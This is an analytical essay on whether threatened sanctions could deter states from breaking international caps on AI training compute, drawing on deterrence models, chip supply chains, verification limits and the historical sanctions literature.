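# Threatened sanctions as a deterrent to breaking limits on AI compute and capabilities

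## What a sanctions threat is and which limits on AI it would protect

Economic sanctions are commercial and financial penalties, such as trade bans, asset freezes and limits on bank transactions, that governments use to influence what another state does. Researchers who have drafted international agreements to limit the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often list sanctions as a means of enforcement. States have not concluded such an agreement, so how sanctions would work in one can only be inferred from evidence in other fields.

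Suppose a state has promised to keep its training runs below a compute threshold, a cap on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. (Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems.) A party that secretly exceeds the cap could gain a model that no other party has, and whatever military or commercial advantage the model brings. If it expects no consequences, it has a good reason to cheat, and the other parties, knowing this, have a good reason not to sign. A threat of sanctions helps only if the tempted state comes to expect that it would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

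In research on sanctions, the sender is the state or coalition that threatens or imposes the penalty, and the target is the state whose conduct it wants to influence. An imposed sanction is a penalty in force, while a threatened sanction is one that the sender has announced, or written into a law or treaty, and that will follow if the target does some stated thing. The Graduate Institute in Geneva (2019), in its data set on United Nations sanctions, counts a threat only if it appears in a formal UN pronouncement or comes from an official in a position to bring the proposal to the UN. Systematic data on threats are fairly recent. When Cliff Morgan and Navin Bapat began the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) project, nobody had collected cases in which a sender threatened sanctions and then did not impose them.

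A ban on selling AI chips to the target can work in several ways. It is a conditional penalty if the sender imposes it only when the target breaks the limit and lifts it when the target complies again. It is steady pressure if the sender keeps it in force for years, whatever the target does in the short run. Often the sender simply wants to keep the target from having the chips. This is denial, and it does not depend on what the target wants or fears, because a state without chips cannot train the model. The American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022, are the main example of denial in AI.

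Many well-known sanctions aim to make a state undo something it has already done, such as occupying territory. Strategists call this compellence. Deterrence aims to prevent an act that has not happened yet, so the target can comply by carrying on as before, without visibly backing down. Limits on AI call mostly for deterrence because a breach is hard to undo. A state that has trained a forbidden model can copy the files and hide the copies, and the states imposing sanctions could hardly check that it had deleted them all. The failure of sanctions to reverse an invasion is therefore rather weak evidence about whether a threat could prevent a training run.

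### When a threat deters

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model when the threat of retaliation deters an attacker. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the reasoning also applies to other acts that the victim may not notice or may blame on the wrong state. An attacker goes ahead only if its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of facing retaliation, where the loss from retaliation is set to 1.

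It is easier to apply the result to sanctions with the loss written out. Let G be what the target gains from the violation and L what it loses if the sender punishes it. Let p_v be the chance of punishment if it violates, and p_c the chance of punishment if it complies. A target that violates expects G − p_v × L. A target that complies expects −p_c × L, since the sender may punish it by mistake or in bad faith. The target therefore refrains if

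(p_v − p_c) × L > G

All four quantities are the target's own estimates, and the sender can only guess at them.

Suppose, for illustration, that p_v is 0.8, p_c is 0.1 and the loss is 100. The left side is then 0.7 × 100, so the threat deters any violation worth less than 70 to the target. If the sender becomes careless and punishes compliant states three times in ten, p_c rises to 0.3 and the threat deters only violations worth less than 50, because a target that is more likely to be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Lowering p_v from 0.8 to 0.6 while p_c stayed at 0.1 would have the same effect.

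The chance of punishment after a violation, p_v, is the chance that the sender detects the violation multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If the sender has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation and follows through 80 percent of the time, p_v is only 0.4. With p_c still at 0.1, threatening a loss of 100 now deters gains below 30. To deter gains below 70 again, the sender would have to threaten a loss of about 233, which the target may find harder to believe.

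The formula also implies that only the part of a penalty that depends on what the target does next can deter. If a sanction will stay in force whatever the target does, p_v and p_c are both 1, the difference is zero, and the sanction deters nothing, however much it hurts. It may still work as denial, but that is a separate mechanism and needs separate evidence. The sender can restore a difference by offering relief. If the existing sanctions cost the target 60, and the sender would lift them with probability 0.5 in return for compliance and never otherwise, a violation forfeits an expected 30 in relief. The sender can also hold a further penalty in reserve. An additional penalty of 40, with the same chances of 0.8 and 0.1 as before, would by itself deter violations that gain the target less than 28.

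Baliga and colleagues separate three mistakes that an injured party can make. A false alarm, where it perceives a violation that did not occur, raises p_c. A detection failure lowers p_v. Misidentification, where it blames the wrong state, lowers p_v for the guilty state and raises p_c for an innocent one. It also has an effect that a two-party analysis would miss. When one state becomes more suspect, the others become less so, and they can cheat with less risk of being blamed. In an AI agreement with several capable parties, a state known for cheating could therefore weaken deterrence for all the others.

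In the model, fewer false alarms and better detection strengthen deterrence, but detecting more violations that are hard to attribute can weaken it. Committing in advance to a retaliation policy also strengthens deterrence, though the best policy is sometimes to respond less after a very ambiguous signal. The model assumes that the injured party gets some benefit from punishing, so it would want to retaliate if it were sure who was guilty. This assumption matters a good deal for sanctions because a sender that has to give up its own exports to punish a violator may not want to, and the model does not cover that case.

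### Why the proposed limits fall on compute

Advocates of these agreements worry about what AI systems can do, but most detailed proposals regulate compute instead of capabilities because it is the one input to AI that outsiders can realistically track. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed, and whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Data and algorithms are much harder to regulate by treaty because anyone with access can copy them at almost no cost, and talent is hard to measure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes much the same case and adds that the compute used to train leading systems has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

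The remaining reason is that a handful of firms dominate each of the supply chain stages below, and a government with authority over any one of them has some control over everything downstream.

| Stage | What it contributes | Dominant firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | The circuit layout of the AI chip | Nvidia, with over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in the early 2020s |
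| Fabrication | The finished silicon | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% of the most advanced AI chips |
| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light that prints the finest circuit patterns | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | The joining of processor and memory | TSMC |

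Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude from this concentration that a coalition could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and in the worst case could halt production. They do not think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. The concentration therefore makes the limit easier to check and gives the sender of a sanctions threat something valuable to withhold. But the firms in the table are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so a threat to cut off chips puts far more pressure on a state outside that group than on the United States. The threat also affects only future supply, so a state that already owns enough chips for the forbidden run can carry it out without buying more.

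The proposals disagree about where to put the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which give a number. In those four, the point at which training becomes illegal ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations (FLOP), a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the lowest figure and includes sanctions among its enforcement tools. Some proposals also cap how fast a cluster of chips may compute, whatever its owner uses it for.

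A cap on computing operations limits AI capabilities only indirectly. Algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute trains a more capable model each year, and a state could stay under the cap and still build a model that the other parties fear. A sanctions threat protects only the rule as written, so it would not deter a state from building a dangerous model that the rule allows.

### What verification can report, and who punishes

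Verification is how parties check on one another, for example through inspections and chip tracking. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, they can establish, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it is used for training. They cannot yet establish much about a model's inner workings. Security features built into chips might one day report how the chips are used, but the views of experts consulted on that idea range from thinking it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to thinking it is impossible.

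Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the uses of compute that a state declares and making sure there are no undeclared ones. They point out that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the weakest check sets the detection rate for the whole regime. In the formula above, p_v can be no higher than this rate.

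The weakest check is probably the search for hidden chips, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls "dark compute". Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but its survey of facilities, which looked only for large sites, located just 15 percent of the total. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At a tenth of that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners are actively hiding them. The 10-megawatt figure, they acknowledge, rests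 on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

How much this matters depends on the cap. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rough rate, 1,000 of them would pass 10^24 operations in about a month, in a building that would probably go unnoticed in satellite images. Passing 10^27 within a year would take around 80,000 chips, which are difficult to conceal. Governments threatening sanctions are therefore least likely to detect violations of the strictest caps.

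A refused inspection could trigger a penalty even without proof of a forbidden training run. In nuclear non-proliferation, a state that refuses to cooperate with inspectors invites the presumption that it is hiding something, and Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could make such a refusal itself a violation. A refusal is much easier to prove than a secret training run. Many findings will still be ambiguous. For example, a company may have rented the chips in a third country, and it may be unclear whether its government knew. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest steps of rising severity, starting with a request for clarification, then closer inspection, a temporary pause of the suspect cluster, and finally a partial penalty.

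The body that verifies compliance is usually not the one that punishes violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states keep their nuclear commitments, but it refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) takes this arrangement as a model for AI and proposes trade restrictions on actors that break compute thresholds. It also proposes technical penalties, such as chips that switch themselves off once they exceed a permitted number of operations. Such chips verify and enforce at once, but sanctions always require a decision after verification, so even a violator caught beyond doubt may escape them if the deciding governments disagree or lose interest.

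The technical literature has mostly not addressed that decision. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter a violation. Baker and colleagues go a little further and list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attack. They note that all of these would harm both sides, so the threat should ideally be strong enough that nobody has to carry it out.

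## The case for holding sanctions in reserve

For decades, most scholars of sanctions thought that they seldom work. In the survey they relied on, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, about a third of the cases were counted as successes, and critics thought even that was too high. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, replied that such surveys miss most of the successes. A target that expects a sanction and would rather concede than suffer it will concede when threatened, so there is no sanction to record. Only five of the survey's 116 cases ended at the threat stage. If Drezner is right, governments that want to protect a limit on AI should focus on making the threat of a penalty credible, in the hope of never having to impose it.

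### The threat game

In most models of sanctions, according to Drezner, the sender threatens to cut off some exchange with the target unless the target complies. If the target agrees, the exchange continues. If it refuses, the sender either backs down or carries out the threat, and in some versions the target then gets a last chance to comply. Each side chooses by predicting what the other will do next, so analysts solve the game by working backward from the last move.

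Suppose the target would gain 40 units from breaking a limit and lose 60 from a lasting sanction. If it is sure that the sender will act, it yields to the threat, because defiance would leave it 20 worse off than compliance, and the sender imposes nothing. If the target would lose only 30 from the sanction, it resists, because defiance still leaves it 10 better off. If the sender then imposes the sanction anyway, perhaps to satisfy its own voters, the sanction visibly fails. The sanctions that researchers can observe are therefore mostly the weak ones.

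Drezner also argues that sanctions are wasteful. They interrupt trade that both sides value, so both do better if they settle beforehand. If each side knew exactly what the other wanted and would do, and they could divide the disputed issue as finely as they liked, the sender would make a threat only when the target would give way, and would never have to impose a sanction.

Governments do impose sanctions, so the theorists had to explain why threats sometimes fail. They borrowed from James Fearon's work on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. A state may hide how determined it is, it may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep a bargain, or the prize may be impossible to share. In an earlier model, Drezner assumed that the two states could not divide the prize and expected to clash again. Each state then fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute,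 which can lead to a long deadlock under sanctions. This is discouraging for threats between the United States and China, because both expect to remain rivals.

### Why the sanctions in force look weak

In most of the other models, one side does not know how determined the other is. In *The success and use of economic sanctions* (1995), Smith studied a sender that does not know whether the target would rather give way or hold out. A target that is going to concede does so early, and Smith writes, in a line quoted by Drezner, that "one may never actually see the sanctions at all". In *A Theory of Economic Sanctions and Issue Linkage* (2004), Lacy and Niou made the target uncertain about the sender as well. They too found that sanctions likely to succeed do so when threatened, and that the sanctions senders impose are mostly those unlikely to succeed. They added that a sender must sometimes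 impose sanctions despite the poor chance of success.

A model that Cliff Morgan and Anne Miers presented in 1999 helps to explain why. They never published it, but *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) sets it out in full. In the model, the sender does not know whether the target is weak, meaning it would give way once sanctions began, or tough, meaning it would endure them.

Imagine 100 such disputes, half with weak targets and half with tough ones. As before, a weak target values the disputed policy at 40 and would lose 60 under a lasting sanction, but it can stop the sanction by yielding after it has lost 10. Compared with backing down, sanctioning a weak target leaves the sender 20 better off, and sanctioning a tough one leaves it 10 worse off.

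If every weak target yielded at the threat, the sender would know that any target still holding out was tough, and would never impose sanctions. Weak targets would notice this and start to hold out. If they all held out, half of the resisting targets would be weak, so sanctions would be worthwhile on average and the sender would always impose them. Weak targets would then do better to yield. In the only stable outcome, weak targets yield some of the time, and the sender sanctions only some of the targets that resist. On these numbers, 25 of the 50 weak targets yield at the threat, and the other 25 hold out alongside the 50 tough ones. The sender sanctions four-fifths of those 75, or 60 targets. Twenty of these are weak and soon give way, and 40 are tough and do not. The sender backs down in the remaining 15 disputes.

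The sender got its way in 45 of the 50 disputes it could ever have won, and in 25 of those 45 it imposed nothing. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would miss those 25 and report a success rate of one in three. But weak targets yield to threats only because the sender punishes four out of five that resist, and most of those sanctions fail. If a government never imposed sanctions, whatever other states did, its threats would soon stop working.

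Selection can distort the record in other ways too. Drezner points out that a sender may consider a threat but say nothing because it expects to fail, which leaves a failure out of the record. The record can also miss successes, because a target may hold back before anyone has threatened it. Even explicit threats are hard to find when the stakes are high, since a target that has given in does not want its public to know and a sender whose bluff has failed does not want to draw attention to it.

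One of Drezner's examples from security policy dates from 1990, when, by his account, the first Bush administration made its approval of a trade agreement with the Soviet Union depend on Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to use force in Lithuania. He counts the threat as a success, but Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in Vilnius in January 1991, so the threat seems to have secured the promise without doing much to restrain Soviet forces.

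### When a sanction succeeds after its threat has failed

Now suppose the target would again lose 60 from the sanction and gain 40 from going ahead, but thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the sender will act. It expects to lose 30, which is less than 40, so it goes ahead. When the sender imposes the sanction, the target learns that the threat was real and yields.

*When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005) builds its theory on cases like this. It argues that a fully informed target would not defy a threat and then give in to the sanction, because it would learn nothing new from the sanction. An imposed sanction can therefore change the target's mind only if the target discovers that it had made a mistake. It may have underestimated the sender's determination or the harm the sanction would do, or wrongly believed that the sanction would be imposed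 and kept in place even if it complied. In the formula from the first section, its estimate of p_v or L was too low, or its estimate of p_c was too high.

Hovi and colleagues use a 1933 dispute to illustrate how a target can misjudge a sender's determination. Soviet police had arrested six British citizens in Moscow, and Britain threatened to act against Soviet imports unless the authorities dropped the trial. The court convicted five of them and imprisoned two. A week later Britain imposed a broad embargo and made clear that it would last only until the prisoners came home. The two governments were talking by June, and soon afterwards the prisoners were freed and both sides withdrew their measures. Hovi and colleagues cannot prove that Moscow had thought the threat was a bluff, but infer it from how fast Moscow changed course. They expect such cases to be rare, because sanctions take time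 to prepare and a determined sender has usually convinced the target before the sanctions start.

Rhodesia's white minority government underestimated the harm sanctions would do. Britain imposed them after the colony declared independence in 1965, and the United Nations made them mandatory in 1966. Ian Smith's government was ready for hardship but expected the sanctions to fade. Instead they lasted and strengthened the black opposition. In 1976 Smith accepted the principle of majority rule within two years, and a final settlement followed in December 1979. Historians disagree about how much the sanctions contributed, since Rhodesia was also losing a guerrilla war and the support of South Africa. Even if they contributed a great deal, the government took more than a decade to learn how much harm they would do.

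In 1992 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya for refusing to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. The Libyans believed that Washington really wanted to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi and would use its veto to keep the sanctions in place even if Libya complied. They gave way after the Council passed a resolution stating that it would suspend the sanctions once the suspects had arrived for trial. When the suspects arrived, the United Nations suspended its sanctions, although the United States kept its own.

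Hovi and colleagues also work out how confident the target must be of punishment before it complies. In their model the sender may be weak and do nothing, moderate and impose a sanction that the target can live with, or tough and impose one that makes the target yield. The target can again stop the heavy sanction of 60 by yielding after it has lost 10. If it plans to do so, it risks only 10 for a chance of gaining 40, so it will comply from the start only if it puts the chance of the heavy sanction above 80 percent. If it could not yield later and had to bear the full 60, it would comply at anything above 67 percent. The option of yielding later thus gives the target more reason to test the threat.

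Milder sanctions help to deter violations even though they would never make the target yield. If the target is certain to face at least a sanction that does 30 units of damage, a 50 percent chance of the heavy sanction is enough to deter it, down from 80 percent, because it can no longer hope to go unpunished.

The model assumes that a target that yields also gives up what it gained, and this assumption fits AI badly. Hovi and colleagues mention the George W. Bush administration's steel tariffs as an exception. In their account, the tariffs had already won the president votes in steel-producing states before the threat of European sanctions led him to withdraw them. A state that has trained a forbidden AI model might likewise keep a hidden copy. If it kept the whole benefit of 40 and could end the sanction by promising to behave after losing only 10, even certain punishment would not deter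 it. The sender would have to keep the sanction in force until the violator had lost more than 40, whatever the violator promised in the meantime.

### What the sender gains by waiting

A threat that works costs the sender almost nothing, while American sanctions around the turn of the century cost the United States $18 billion a year in lost exports, by one estimate that Drezner cites. The target is also better off when the threat alone works. In Hovi and colleagues' comparison of outcomes, a successful sanction always leaves both sides worse off than if the target had never violated the rule, and both lose more the longer the target takes to yield.

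Continued trade may itself discourage conflict, because it gives each side something to lose. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) combines a model of trade with a model of diplomacy and war and applies it to Russia and Ukraine. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine cut back its trade with Russia. In the model, this reduced the economic damage a war would do to Ukraine but made war more likely. The result is a reason to count lost trade among the drawbacks of early sanctions, but because it comes from a calibrated model of a single conflict, it is weak evidence of how large that drawback is.

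Holding sanctions in reserve also preserves the sender's leverage. According to *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a dominant economy gains power over others because specialisation and scale make alternative suppliers poor substitutes, and other countries can protect themselves by giving up some of the gains from trade. A state that still buys most of its AI chips from the sender's coalition has a lot to lose from a cut-off, but once it has been cut off, it has a strong reason to build up its own industry. Waiting has a drawback that does not arise with most goods, because every chip the coalition sells in the meantime adds to the stock the target could later use to break the limit.

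All of this gives a determined sender good reason to be open about its plans. Hovi and colleagues reject the idea that it should hide its strength, or begin with mild measures and surprise the target with severe ones later. Such a surprise would make the imposed sanction more likely to succeed, but only because it had also made the violation more likely, and the sender would prefer no violation at all. The same reasoning applies to the graduated responses that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings. If the parties publish every penalty in advance, the target can take the most severe one into account before it acts, whereas it may assume that a penalty left for governments to settle in a crisis will never be imposed.

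### What the target must believe

Sanctions held in reserve can deter a target only if it knows beforehand what would trigger them and roughly how much damage they would do. A numerical cap on training compute makes the trigger clearer than a ban on "dangerous" systems would. A government that is confident it can replace foreign chips within a couple of years will expect little damage, and if it is wrong, it will find out only after the violation.

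The target must also believe that the penalty will follow a violation, which depends on detection as well as the sender's resolve. In the example, the target complied only if it thought the chance of the heavy sanction was above 67 or 80 percent, so the threat would fail if inspectors caught only half of all violations.

Finally, the target has to expect that complying will spare it from sanctions. The existing American chip controls, for example, can give China a reason to respect a compute limit only if Beijing believes that Washington would relax them in return. In the Libyan case, the body that imposed the sanctions also wrote down the terms for suspending them, and an AI agreement could include such terms from the start.

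The theory also assumes that the target can choose whether to comply. A government that cannot control its own AI companies may be unable to comply, in which case neither the threat nor the sanction helps. Sanctions can also take the choice away, so that they succeed through denial rather than threats. Hovi and colleagues cite George Lopez and David Cortright's argument that sanctions on Iraq succeeded because they cut Saddam Hussein's revenue and blocked the materials he needed for weapons of mass destruction.

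There is also some doubt about whether governments reason this way. Morgan and Kobayashi tested more detailed predictions of the Morgan and Miers model on 625 threats made between 1945 and 2005. The model predicts, for example, that a target will yield more readily when the issue matters more to the sender, because the sender is then more likely to follow through. In fact, threats over such issues succeeded less often, and the other predictions also found little support. Morgan and Kobayashi still think that threats matter, despite this weak evidence for the mechanism in Morgan's own model. However, their measure of importance was crude. They treated an issue as important to the sender if it concerned military action, territory or arms supplies, and targets also have the most reason to resist on those issues.

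Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that the models misrepresent the cost of sanctions. A government passes a law, and firms on both sides then look for ways around it, find other partners or close down. Most of the cost may come from this adjustment, which is soon over and which lifting the sanction would not undo. In the example, the target would lose the whole 60 as soon as the sanction took hold. It would have good reason to yield to a believable threat, but yielding after that point would recover none of the 60 and would mean giving up the 40 as well. On this view, there is still a case for threats, but a sender whose threat has failed can expect little from imposing the sanction, except perhaps that other states will believe its next threat.

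## The cases for restricting chips now, for force, and for managed compliance

A threatened sanction protects a limit on AI only if the target believes the threat and the sender carries it out when tested. Some people who worry about powerful AI would rather not depend on either condition. They would withhold chips now, whatever the target promises, or have states threaten to attack a rival's data centres. An influential school of lawyers argues instead that states mostly break treaties by accident, so penalties of any kind don't address the cause.

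### Withholding chips now

Unlike a threat, restricting chips now does not depend for its effect on what the target wants or fears. The government imposing the restrictions has already acted, so it does not need the resolve to carry out a threat during a crisis. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from acquiring the millions of chips it would need to match the United States. However, he wanted the controls to preserve an American lead, not to protect an agreement that both countries had signed.

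Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, distinguishes this kind of policy from sanctions and calls it a strategic embargo. The sender withholds particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's military capabilities. It does not offer to resume sales if the adversary changes its behavior, so the policy is not coercive. Chip controls may therefore succeed as denial without changing Chinese policy, if they leave China with fewer chips. For the same reason, the many sanctions that failed to change a government's policy are weak evidence against chip controls.

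A lower cap requires a tighter embargo. On the rough figures given earlier, a state needs about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips to pass 10^27 operations within a year. If smugglers bring in 5,000 a year and the state has no other supply, collecting that many will take 16 years. But 1,000 chips can pass 10^24 operations in about a month, so the same rate of smuggling would let the state break the strictest cap, 10^24, in the first year.

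*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends denying AI chips mainly to terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track shipments and inventories and use chips that report their location, much as they guard uranium. The paper recommends deterrence instead against superpowers. It also advises the United States to make its own advanced chips, because a crisis over Taiwan could cut off its supply. China has the same reason to build a chip industry, and an embargo strengthens that reason.

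### Selling chips to keep the buyer dependent

This is the main argument of those who would keep selling. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough of its less advanced chips to keep developers there reliant on American technology. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has argued that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors, although his company profits from the sales. Both men were concerned with commercial leadership, but their argument also bears on enforcing a treaty, because a government that sells no chips cannot threaten to cut off sales.

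The difficulty is that chips keep working after deliveries stop. Suppose the sender sells 40,000 H100s a year. After two years the buyer owns 80,000, enough to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year. If it cheated it would still lose all future deliveries, but it could finish the forbidden run without them. So the sender keeps some leverage, but only by selling the buyer the chips it needs to cheat. The sender could avoid this by renting out chips in its own data centres, because the buyer would then own none and the sender could cut off access at once. But a government that feared being cut off would probably be reluctant to rely on rented chips for anything important.

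Dependence on imports may also be a poor guide to how much a cut-off would hurt. Pape points to the blockades of Britain in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Britain imported a larger share of its food each time, yet none of the blockades starved it into submission, because its ability to make up for shortages grew faster than its dependence. He also looks at two small states that relied almost completely on one neighbour. Lesotho gave in to South Africa in 1983 and Nepal to India at the end of the decade, but South African commandos were raiding Lesotho at the time, and Nepal was in a democratic upheaval. He concludes that the evidence that dependence makes states give in is not strong.

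He suggests a better test, which is to see whether landlocked states adjust their policies in advance to suit the neighbours they depend on. If they do, dependence deters them without an explicit threat, and a list of sanctions cases would not include this effect.

Whether to sell or withhold chips therefore depends on how many the target already has. If it has far fewer than it needs for a forbidden run, an embargo can keep it short for a while. Once it has enough, an embargo can no longer prevent the run, and the sender can only threaten to withhold what the target will want next.

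### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a great power would let a rival build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and gain what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power. For example, it might learn to find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving other states unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Either outcome would give other states reason to fear for their survival.

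They would then have reason to threaten sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. If every superpower can do this to the others, none dares to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe the AI superpowers are already in it. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

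They mention two precedents for preventive attack: Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. The examples show that people seriously consider preventive attack when a rival is about to gain a powerful weapon, but that governments may decide against it.

The size of the prize is the main reason to doubt that sanctions could do the same work. Suppose a government values a strategic monopoly at 1,000 and must spend 50 on the project. A sanction that would cost it 100, with the earlier chances of 0.8 if it violates and 0.1 if it complies, adds an expected 70 to the price of cheating. The total of 120 is nowhere near enough. Sabotage works on the prize itself. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, the government refrains when

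(1 − s) × 1,000 < 120

which means that s has to be above 88 percent. Without the sanction it would have to be above 95 percent. The sanction helps a little, but the saboteur must still be almost certain to succeed.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes this certainty. The essay, which gives its author's view and not necessarily the institute's, accepts that states will not remain passive while a rival pursues superintelligence. It lists seven conditions for deterrence. The other side must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The other side must believe that the deterring state is able and willing to act. The threatened cost must exceed the net gain, and the other side's leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

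According to the essay, the red line is the weakest part of MAIM. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems improve AI without human help. He expects this to take months and to be visible enough to disrupt. Others think it could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. It is also about the latest point at which a rival could step in. AI systems take over research work gradually, so there may never be a single step that justifies an attack.

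Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make automated research possible, is not much easier. A model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model after training by connecting it to tools. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from outside.

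Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state that cannot see a violation cannot make a convincing threat to punish it. To get around this, the state would have to threaten things that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, and the target may resist that as blackmail. A trade penalty for refusing inspection would be a fairly mild threat of this kind, although the essay does not propose it.

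The essay's other main objection is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites and owners, and an operator under attack can turn off the power. It would also be hard to hit enough of the chips with missiles, and nobody could mistake a missile strike for an accident. In the tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample.

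If the essay is right, s is far below 88 percent and the threat fails in the example, at least if leaders weigh average outcomes, as the calculation assumes. Cautious leaders might refuse to risk an enormous investment on a project that a rival could well wreck, and in a close race even a short delay could give the other side the lead. The essay acknowledges that caution could have this effect, but adds that fear of losing the race could just as easily make leaders reckless.

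A state that cannot guarantee the failure of a rival's project has to threaten some wider punishment. It could threaten attacks on assets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater danger of war, or sanctions, the essay's own example of deterrence by punishment. The essay proposes avoiding this problem by drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Sanctions are also more likely to deter violations of this earlier line, because a state that has only begun to assemble chips is still a long way from a strategic monopoly. A single violation gains it less, and other states have longer to respond.

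### Whether sanctions work without force

Pape reached a similar doubt about economic pressure by examining the historical record. The 1990 edition of the survey by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions beforehand, and no other explanation, especially military force, was more credible. Only five of the 40 met all three conditions.

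| Pape's verdict on the claimed successes | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Force or the threat of force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 |
| The evidence does not settle the matter | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Even the five are not very impressive. In one, the Soviet Union released the British prisoners in 1933, but Pape considers the issue trivial and sees no evidence that Moscow wanted to keep them. In another, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel. He attributes the end of white rule in Rhodesia to guerrillas, who gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid in the mid-1970s, rather than to sanctions.

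He argues this is because modern states are hard to coerce. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the country's interests, governments find substitutes for lost goods, and rulers can shift the burden onto groups without power. Sanctions that did more economic damage were not more successful either. The target lost 4.6 percent or more of its national product in only eight of the cases he accepts as sanctions, and these included one success and one unclear case. By his account, Iraq lost 48 percent for more than five years and still did not give in.

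If sanctions work best on minor issues, as Pape suggests, they are poorly suited to enforcing a limit on AI. He thought in 1997 that an oil boycott could plausibly make Libya surrender the Lockerbie suspects, because the demand did not threaten the country's territory, security or wealth, or the regime's hold on power. Libya handed them over two years later, under milder sanctions. A government that expects AI to decide its future security and wealth would have much more to lose by complying than Libya did.

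Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the survey, replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (Elliott 1998) that Pape had mistaken its purpose, which was to find out whether and how sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. The survey's scoring fits her description. It rated the policy result and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4 each, multiplied the two, and counted 9 or more as a success. A "modest" contribution to a "somewhat successful" result was therefore enough, even if military force had contributed more. Pape (1998) stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

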